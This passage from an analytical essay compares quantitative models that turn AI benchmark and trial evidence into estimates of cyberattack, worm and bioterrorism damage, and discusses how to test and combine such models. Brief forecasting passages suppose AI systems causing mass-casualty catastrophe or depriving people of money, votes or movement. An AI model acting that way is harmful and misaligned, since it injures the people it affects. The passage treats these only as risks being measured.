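The order no longer matters, so there is nothing to average. Each factor's Shapley value is simply the logarithm of the number by which AI multiplies it. The team then divides each value by the sum of their absolute sizes to get percentages:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 100 | 110 | 1.1 | 9% |
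| Attempts per gang | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 38% |
| Probability of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 | 44% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million | 1.1 | 9% |

A factor that falls gets a negative share. If one factor doubled and another halved, their shares would be 50 and −50 percent, although the risk hadn't changed. The shares also don't show how large the change was, so a scenario in which AI raised the risk by 2 percent could have the same shares as one in which it raised the risk tenfold.

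No factor was the main driver in all nine models. A factor that accounted for most of the increase in one model often had little effect, or even a negative one, in another. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor, partly because the language model's estimates allowed for the risk that more frequent attacks would attract the police. The paper also breaks down the probability of success by tactic, but its summary lists three tactics that AI helps most, while its detailed results list five.

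Using these shares to decide where to spend money on defence would be a mistake, because they show where AI has raised the risk, not where the risk is easiest to lower. When factors are multiplied, halving any one of them halves the total, whether AI contributed 44 percent of the increase through that factor or nothing. A defender needs to know what it would cost to halve each factor.

### Newer AI and the limits of the mapping

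To use the models, an analyst has to reduce an AI's test results to a single point on each benchmark's difficulty scale, which requires rough approximation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent of the 37 Cybench tasks that Anthropic had tested, or about 20 tasks out of the full 42. The team assumed these were the 20 easiest. Among the tasks for which the team had the language model's estimates, the hardest at or below that level was number 19.

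On BountyBench, the best system the team knew of had solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 from easiest to hardest. The team summed these ranks to get 113, then counted up from the easiest task, adding ranks for as long as the total stayed within 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team treated the system as able to solve tasks 1 to 14 and nothing harder. It had actually failed 12 of those 14 tasks and solved three harder ones. If an attack depends on one difficult skill, an AI that has that skill and few others could be far more dangerous than its place on the scale suggests.

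There also seems to be an error in the setup for the human experts' estimates, which covered only five of the BountyBench tasks. The paper gives the chosen task a rank of 13, just below the limit of 14, but it is 16th in the list of tasks. If the list is right, the team should have chosen a much easier task under its own rule, the one ranked third, and the experts' estimate of the risk from 2025's AI would probably have been lower.

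Scores on Cybench rose quickly while the project was under way. GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of the tasks in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20 percent in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent later that year. On BountyBench, the best scores rose from 5 to 12.5 percent during 2025, but the public leaderboard didn't include the newest models. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports that AI became dramatically better at exploiting software flaws in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. The "state of the art" in the nine cyberattack models is therefore out of date, and their estimates for saturated benchmarks are probably a better guide to the strongest current AI models.

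An analyst can move along the scale without questioning anyone again, as the team intended. But the scale ends once an AI model solves every task, so two models that do so get the same risk even if one is far more capable. The graph therefore stops reflecting progress when progress may matter most. Extending the scale requires harder tests and new estimates. Analysts should also update the baseline periodically, since attackers' habits and ransom sizes can change greatly from one year to the next.

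### Two models with fewer parts

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research group, has published two models that also turn evidence about AI capabilities into estimates of harm. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk that an individual or very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. Halstead and Righetti's report covers worms (programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer) that destroy or encrypt data.

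| | SaferAI's cyber models | Bioterrorism model | Worm model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | expected damage per year in nine scenarios | yearly chance of an epidemic, and expected deaths | expected damage in a year from the first major worm |
| Evidence about AI | benchmark tasks solved | trials of how much AI helps people | trial of how much AI helps hackers |
| Structure | four factors, with success split into steps | six factors, some of them split by type of person | capability, willingness and damage |
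| Source of estimates | nine experts for one scenario, a language model for the rest | the author, with 11 reviewers | the authors and a survey with 17 to 21 respondents per wave |
| Effect of AI | higher risk in seven of nine scenarios | from 0.15% to 1.0% a year | about $1–10 billion more a year |

The GovAI models start from a hypothetical trial instead of a benchmark. In the bioterrorism trial, AI enables an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to do the necessary laboratory work, and a panel of experts judges its help with planning satisfactory. In the worm trial, AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone for three months, to develop the most powerful kind of exploit (a tool that takes advantage of a software flaw). These results are much closer to the inputs of the risk models than a score on a hacking contest is. But trials with people are slow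 and expensive, and a new AI model can make their results obsolete, so SaferAI chose benchmarks.

The bioterrorism model divides the population considered into biologists with laboratory doctorates, science and engineering graduates, and everyone else. For each group, it multiplies the number of people by the share who could make a virus, the share who would escape detection, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths. Unlike a single average for the whole population, these separate figures show who the threat comes from as well as how much it grows. On the rounded figures in Righetti's summary, before subtracting those who are caught or stopped, the biologists account for about half of the expected attempts without AI and less than a tenth with it. With AI, measures aimed at professional laboratories would therefore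 miss most of the risk.

With AI, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90 percent range for the second figure is 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates, with a median of 2,000 deaths without AI and 8,000 with it. These numbers need the same care as Bates's. The summary gives a 0.15 percent chance of an epidemic and 2.5 million deaths if one occurs, which multiply to 3,750 expected deaths, not 2,000. The 2,000 is probably the median of a simulation with a long upper tail, which would make the mean higher.

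The worm model differs most from SaferAI's in its findings. SaferAI found no dominant factor, but Halstead and Righetti identify a single bottleneck, the development of those powerful exploits. They rely partly on a natural experiment. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. Within two months, other attackers had used them in two of the most damaging worms ever, WannaCry and NotPetya, which the report estimates cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. Once the exploits were available, the remaining steps evidently weren't much of an obstacle. In such a case, modelling a long chain of steps adds little, because nearly all of AI's effect passes through one node.

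The median expert in the survey expected AI to reach this threshold in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but they answered before Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now consider these dates conservative. Respondents also directly estimated the total damage from all worms. Their median estimate was two to five times as high with AI, at tens of billions of dollars. The risk model's $1–10 billion isn't directly comparable because it covers only the increase in damage from the first major worm.

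The authors, the experts and the superforecasters broadly agreed on the size of the risk, but disagreed a good deal about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers already are. Such disagreements can matter even when they cancel out in the total. Suppose two experts think that 4 percent of hacking groups are able and willing to release a worm. One believes that 40 percent are able and a tenth of those are willing, and the other that 10 percent are able and four tenths of those are willing. If AI made half of all groups able, and the share of those willing stayed the same, the first expert's figure would rise only to 5 percent and the second's to 20 percent.

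## Testing a graph and comparing it with a direct forecast

The two imaginary experts on worms agreed about the risk until one of their numbers changed. Changing a graph's numbers is the easiest way to test it because it needs no new evidence. An analyst can then change the arrows, redraw the whole problem, and compare the graph's total with an estimate made without the graph. Checking the graph against actual events comes last because it takes longest.

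### Varying the inputs

In the compute example, C → K → H, five numbers give a 7.5 percent probability of harm. Keeping compute scarce removes 61 percent of that risk. Suppose the analyst writes down a plausible range for each number and moves one at a time, leaving the other four alone:

| Input | Range | Probability of harm | Share of risk removed by keeping compute scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(C) | 0.4 to 0.8 | 5.9% to 9.0% | 51% to 68% |
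| P(K given C) | 0.3 to 0.7 | 5.2% to 9.7% | 44% to 70% |
| P(K given no C) | 0.02 to 0.3 | 6.9% to 9.0% | 80% to 25% |
| P(H given K) | 0.05 to 0.5 | 2.4% to 17.7% | 41% to 67% |
| P(H given no K) | 0.001 to 0.05 | 6.9% to 10.1% | 70% to 36% |

The forecast depends far more on the probability of harm given the capability than on any other input. The most important input for the policy is the chance that the capability appears even when compute is scarce, which hardly affects the forecast. An analyst should therefore run this test on the answer that somebody will act on, which may not be the total.

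Moving one input at a time also understates the overall uncertainty. If all five inputs are at the low end of their ranges, the probability of harm is 0.7 percent, and if all five are at the high end, it is 33 percent. Neither extreme is likely unless the forecaster's errors are strongly correlated.

SaferAI tested its ransomware model this way and found that the estimated damage depends much more on an AI's BountyBench score than on its Cybench score. It suggests this is because BountyBench's tasks are harder and more realistic, so experts learn more from them. An evaluator with time for only one of the two should probably run BountyBench.

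Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues organised suggested a related check using Shapley values, which divide a change in risk among the factors. The analyst repeats the calculation with different experts' answers and sees whether the factors keep the same order of importance. If they do, the model is at least internally coherent, but it could still be wrong because every expert answers questions about the same graph.

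### Changing an arrow and redrawing the problem

The next test is to add or remove one arrow that a sensible critic would dispute. The analyst has to refill the affected table carefully, or the result will mix the change in structure with a change in the average probability. Suppose the critic thinks compute also affects harm directly. The analyst raises the probability of harm given the capability from 0.2 to 0.3 when compute is plentiful and leaves it at 0.2 when compute is scarce. The total rises from 7.5 to 10.5 percent because the average of the two figures is now higher, not because of the arrow. To test the arrow alone, the new figures should average out to the old 0.2, as 0.22 and 0.05 did in the earlier comparison of the two graphs. The forecast then stays the same, and any change in the effect of a policy comes from the structure.

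The same applies to removing an arrow. Without the arrow from compute to capability, the capability should have a probability of 0.34 whatever happens to compute. The forecast is again unchanged, but limiting compute now has no effect.

Redrawing the problem with a different structure takes more work but often reveals more. Suppose the health ministry models hospital closures from the attackers' side, with 20 gangs that each make 15 attempts a year and succeed 2 percent of the time, which gives six closures a year. A second analyst starts from the 200 hospitals. Each has a serious computer outage about once in 20 years, and attackers cause a tenth of those outages, which gives one closure a year. Because the two figures are so far apart, the analysts look for an error they wouldn't otherwise have looked for. Perhaps the first counted break-ins that didn't close anything, or the second relied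 on records that blame technical faults for undetected attacks.

The method of combining answers can also count as a rival form. *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* fitted distributions to reviewers' answers on Carlsmith's premises, and the median risk fell from about 9 percent to below 1 percent, although the answers were the same.

### Comparing the total with a direct estimate

Experts should write down a direct estimate of the outcome before they see the graph's total, because people tend to stay close to a number they have just read. If the two differ, the analyst can work out what would reconcile them. Suppose the graph gives 2 percent and an expert gives 10. For the expert's figure to be right, either the graph is missing routes with a combined chance of about 8 percent, or the probabilities of its steps, multiplied together, are too low by a factor of five. The expert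 can usually say which is closer to what they had in mind.

Bioterrorism risk has been estimated both with a model and by direct forecast. Righetti's model put the yearly chance of an epidemic started by an individual or very small group at 0.15 percent without AI and 1.0 percent with it. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters directly estimated the overall chance of any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models passed certain tests. These figures should be higher than Righetti's because the question was broader, so the two methods agree fairly well. This agreement is mild reassurance at best, since both groups probably read the same research.

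Direct estimates aren't a reliable standard either, because they vary so widely that an analyst could find one to match almost any graph. When FRI brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent.

### Does splitting a question improve the answer?

The case for graphs rests on Pearl's idea that people judge small questions better than large ones. Psychologists have tested versions of this idea, mostly on topics simpler than AI risk.

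Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities*, ran two experiments comparing direct estimates with "conditioned" ones. In a conditioned estimate, a person judges the probability of an event separately for each outcome of a related event, such as the probability of a closure if there is an attack and if there isn't. The experimenter then combines the answers in a weighted average.

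Kleinmuntz and colleagues found the conditioned estimates more reliable and more accurate than direct ones. They attribute this to the arithmetic, which reduces random errors and makes overly extreme answers less common.

Splitting a question into parts can reduce random error or increase it. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack has a probability of 0.5 and every judgement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the chance of closure is 0.5 with an attack and 0.3 without one, the combined estimate has a standard deviation of 0.075, a quarter less than a direct estimate would have. If the two chances are 0.9 and 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.108, slightly worse than for a direct estimate, because an error in the probability of an attack now has a larger effect on the result. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*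 derives a general expression for this kind of error from the properties of the separate judgements.

In their 1996 experiments, Kleinmuntz and colleagues tested a weighted average, whereas the SaferAI models and Carlsmith's argument multiply estimates, which lets errors build up. If each of five estimates is typically wrong by a factor of 1.3, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.8 when the errors are independent, and 3.7 when they are all in the same direction. Multiplying may still be better than estimating directly, since a direct estimate for a rare event could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but the 1996 experiments are weak evidence that it is.

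Another experiment, reported in *Divide and conquer?*, found no benefit from breaking an estimate into components. Participants estimated quantities of the kind listed in an almanac, giving five points on a probability distribution for each, such as the value they thought the quantity had an even chance of exceeding. One group did this directly. A second estimated components chosen by the experimenter, who also supplied the formula for combining them, and a third chose its own components. Neither kind of decomposition made the estimates more accurate or the stated uncertainty more realistic.

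Splitting a question can also push the answer in a particular direction. According to support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each description. Suppose an expert's evidence has a strength of 1 for "the hospital closes" and 9 for "it stays open", so the expert gives closure a 10 percent chance. An analyst then lists attacks, floods, failed updates and fires as separate causes. Each cause brings different examples to mind, with strengths of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The total strength for closure is now 1.8, so without any new information its estimated chance rises to 1.8 / 10.8, or 17 percent.

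A graph with many alternative causes may make an outcome look too likely, while a long chain of required steps tends to make it look too unlikely, as in the multiple-stage fallacy. An analyst can partly guard against both errors by drawing the problem both ways.

### The argument over SaferAI's models

When SaferAI presented its cyber models online and invited criticism, a critic named Fabien questioned the whole approach. He expected better estimates from showing experts the AI model itself, along with everything known about its abilities, and asking them for the median yearly damage. He could learn little from benchmark scores about the likely impact of a system like Claude Mythos.

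He also argued that the models leave out effects large enough to change the answer. Attacks may multiply once they become very profitable, and companies that lose too much money will improve their defences. Governments may step in, and defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own software. Experts who estimate the total can allow for all of these effects, but the SaferAI models can't.

The SaferAI team replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer and agree on them more readily. With a broad question, each expert may imagine a different scenario, so nobody can tell whether two experts disagree about the risk or about what the question means. The team added that a direct estimate doesn't show where the risk comes from. It cited the 1996 experiments and two older studies as evidence for splitting questions, but acknowledged that they may not apply to this kind of model. It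 agreed that the models' biggest drawback is probably that they are static.

Fabien was unimpressed that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. He argued that if they agree on all the narrow questions but not on the total, they must disagree about how to get from the narrow answers to the total. Using only their narrow answers then hides this disagreement inside a model that the organisers chose.

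He is right that the static model leaves out how attackers and defenders react. Suppose 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, each success causes $1 million in damage, and AI doubles the chance of success from 5 to 10 percent. In a static model, total damage doubles from $100 million to $200 million. If higher profits lead the gangs to make 50 percent more attempts, damage reaches $300 million. If companies then improve their defences and the chance of success falls to 6 percent, damage drops to $180 million. The static figure could therefore be too high or too low, and we couldn't find out which by improving the estimate for one step of the attack.

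Experts may still judge these reactions poorly when they estimate the total. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters considered how likely a catastrophe would be if AI advanced rapidly. Some expected warning events to prompt protective rules before a disaster could kill 10 percent of humanity, and others didn't. So direct forecasters consider reactions that a graph may leave out, but they disagree about them.

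The team's strongest argument is that a graph shows where the risk comes from. The team measures bottlenecks by taking the logarithm of each step's chance of success and calculating that step's share of the total. If an attack has two steps, with chances of 0.5 and 0.25, the second accounts for two thirds of the difficulty. In the ransomware model, attackers without AI find it harder to gain extra privileges on a machine than to move to other machines in the network. With the best AI of late 2025, moving to other machines is harder. An estimate of total damage would not reveal this change. A company can use the finding to decide what to protect, though it is only as reliable as the model.

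Nobody has compared the two methods on AI risk, so neither has been shown to be more accurate. The team hopes to use both and to adjust the detailed model where it conflicts with the broad estimate, but questioning experts about a single scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000. A useful first experiment would be to give experts the full scenario, including the assumption that defences stay the same, and ask them to estimate the total damage. If their estimates still differed from the model's, vague wording would no longer be a good explanation for the difference.

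### Direct forecasts from language models

Cost is less of an obstacle to direct forecasts than it was. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which language models forecast catastrophes. It uses four leading models. At its launch in September, these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models make forecasts weekly. Each model searches the web, chooses what to read and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources.

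The table compares the four models' median answer with the answers FRI's panel of human experts gave to a similar question. The outcome is a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population.

| By | AIRO, September 2026 | Expert panel, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent for Opus 5 to 7.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Two of the models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, so their forecasts are far from independent.

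AIRO also links risk to capability, as a graph would. The models forecast the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, six months ahead. Each then assumes that the score lands at the 75th percentile of its forecast. Under that assumption, the forecast risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is 1.42 times as high, which would raise the headline figure from 0.47 to about 0.67 percent. A modeller whose graph implies a tenfold increase under the same assumption should be able to explain the difference.

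It is unclear how far to trust that factor. A model matched the best human forecasters on FRI's ForecastBench in July 2026, but that benchmark uses ordinary forecasting questions, not conditional ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when FRI tested language models on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The researchers he spoke to thought the models had improved since but were still behind the best humans.

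The factor also isn't a causal effect. A high score in six months might come with heavier investment or weaker regulation, which would raise the risk on their own. As a possible remedy, Alexander describes having an AI forecast every combination of the relevant conditions, even if ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 of them, and then comparing cases that differ only in the condition of interest. This is the same idea as controlling for a confounder. FRI is testing whether AI can do this with the strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

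AI progress has been especially hard to forecast. According to Alexander, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and it had solved one by November. This miss alone proves little, but he says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress every year. Direct forecasts of the risk may share that error.

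### When the outcome can't serve as the test

Insurers can test a flood model against flood records. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues explain that AI risk models can't be tested this way because the catastrophes haven't happened, near misses are poorly documented, and waiting for a disaster would defeat the purpose of the model.

A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the size of the risk. A decade without one has a probability of 90 percent if the yearly risk is 1 percent, and 99 percent if the yearly risk is 0.1 percent, so it favours the lower figure by a factor of only 1.1. A forecast of catastrophe will also look wrong afterwards if it prompts effective safeguards.

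In their paper on thresholds, Jackson and colleagues propose testing the network in other ways. They adapt a framework by Pitchforth and Mengersen that borrows from psychology, where researchers have to judge whether a questionnaire measures something they can't observe directly. They adapt five of its seven tests to AI-enabled cyberattack:

- Nomological validity: the nodes and arrows fit what researchers already know about how attacks unfold.
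- Face validity: experts agree that the network appears to measure what it should.
- Content validity: the network covers the whole risk and omits no important variable, such as attackers tricking employees.
- Concurrent validity: its results agree with other measures of risk, such as exercises in which testers play the attacker.
- Predictive validity: given only earlier data, it predicts incidents that have since happened.

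The two they leave out compare a network with models of similar and of unrelated systems.

Face validity is the weakest of the five, particularly if the experts who approve the network also helped build it. Concurrent validity means little if the modeller has already used the same exercises to fill in the tables. Predictive validity is the most demanding, and Jackson and colleagues suggest two test cases. In early 2025 a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations within a month. Later that year a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in a spying campaign. The analyst also needs to check what the network predicts for months in which nothing happened, because a network that predicted a major attack every month would pass both tests.

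Experiments can test single arrows. The workshop participants suggested trials that measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers. Suppose the graph assumes that access to the model raises a novice's chance of completing a task from 10 to 30 percent. Suppose also that in a trial with 100 people in each group, 12 succeed without the model and 18 with it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase runs from about −4 to 16 percentage points, so the assumed 20 points look too high. The analyst should make this comparison before using the results to update the graph, because those results can't independently test the updated graph.

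A forecast of ordinary yearly damage is easier to check. If the graph implies that AI has multiplied losses by ten but the yearly figures show no rise, something in the graph needs revising. SaferAI hasn't yet compared its models with incident data, and the comparison will be harder because sources disagree about the damage.

### Questions that resolve soon

A graph's intermediate nodes may resolve decades before its outcome does. FRI used conditional trees to try to find the nodes most worth watching. McCaslin and colleagues wrote 75 precise questions about possible events, drawing on their interviews with experts and forecasters. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely AI would be to cause human extinction by 2100 if the event happened and if it didn't.

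The researchers ranked questions by value of information, which measures how much the answer would move a forecast on average, taking into account how likely each answer is. Suppose the ministry puts the chance of a hospital closure at 10 percent and considers two questions:

- An even chance of a yes, which would move the forecast to 15 percent, while a no would move it to 5 percent.
- A one in 1,000 chance of a yes, which would move the forecast to 90 percent, while a no would leave it almost unchanged.

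If we measure uncertainty by variance, answering the undramatic question would reduce it by 2.8 percent on average, and answering the dramatic one by only 0.7 percent.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten popular questions about AI from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among questions due to resolve between 2050 and 2070, theirs were 11 times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

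Even the best question would resolve an average of only 6.3 percent of the forecasters' uncertainty. It asks whether, by 2050, AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual. The best question due by 2030, about AI systems that deprive many people of money, votes or movement, would resolve 3.6 percent. The best popular question would resolve 0.28 percent.

These scores come from eight people who were relatively sceptical about AI risk and made some of their forecasts in under a minute. The concerned experts were more interested in questions about whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI. A modeller should therefore include near-term nodes that each side considers informative. The scores also measure only how much people expect to change their minds. FRI hopes to find out whether their minds do change as the questions begin to resolve in 2030.

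### Combining several models

The workshop participants increasingly agreed that the field will need several models of the same risk. Weather forecasters and researchers who study epidemics already combine models using Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model's forecast by the probability, judged from its past performance, that it is the best one. According to the workshop paper, this gives weather forecasters well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the unweighted set of models does.

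Forecasters can weight weather models by their track records because they can check the forecasts every day. They can't do this with forecasts of AI catastrophe, but they can base the weights partly on how well each model forecasts near-term nodes, the events in the graph that will be resolved soon. Suppose one model puts the risk of a disaster at 2 percent and another puts it at 20 percent. With equal weights, the average is 11 percent. Suppose also that the first model gave a 20 percent chance of a certain kind of incident this year, the second gave 60 percent, and the incident happens. The second model should now get three times the weight of the first, which raises the average to 15.5 percent. This assumes that a model that forecasts incidents well also forecasts disasters well, which might not be true.

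The average is also less informative than the gap between the models. A minister who hears only "11 percent" won't learn that one model assumes companies will improve their defences and the other assumes they won't. Whether companies will improve their defences may deserve more research than anything else in either model.

Models can disagree about the size of a risk and still agree about what to do. In this invented example, two models estimate how much damage each of three policies would prevent in a year:

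| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Damage without new policies | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Prevented by faster patching | $30 million | $450 million |
| Prevented by better backups | $20 million | $250 million |
| Prevented by staff training | $5 million | $100 million |

Both models rank the policies in the same order. This often happens when a model multiplies its factors. If the models disagree mainly about the number of gangs, that disagreement raises or lowers every policy's benefit by the same proportion. Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement on the ranking may matter more for decisions than an accurate total.

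Agreement on the order of interventions is enough for a ministry that has already decided to spend the money and wants to know where, but not for one still deciding whether to spend it. If faster patching costs $50 million a year, it is well worth the money in model B but not in model A. A regulator enforcing a limit on total risk also needs an estimate of the total. And if both models leave out how gangs respond to better patching, they could agree on the wrong order.
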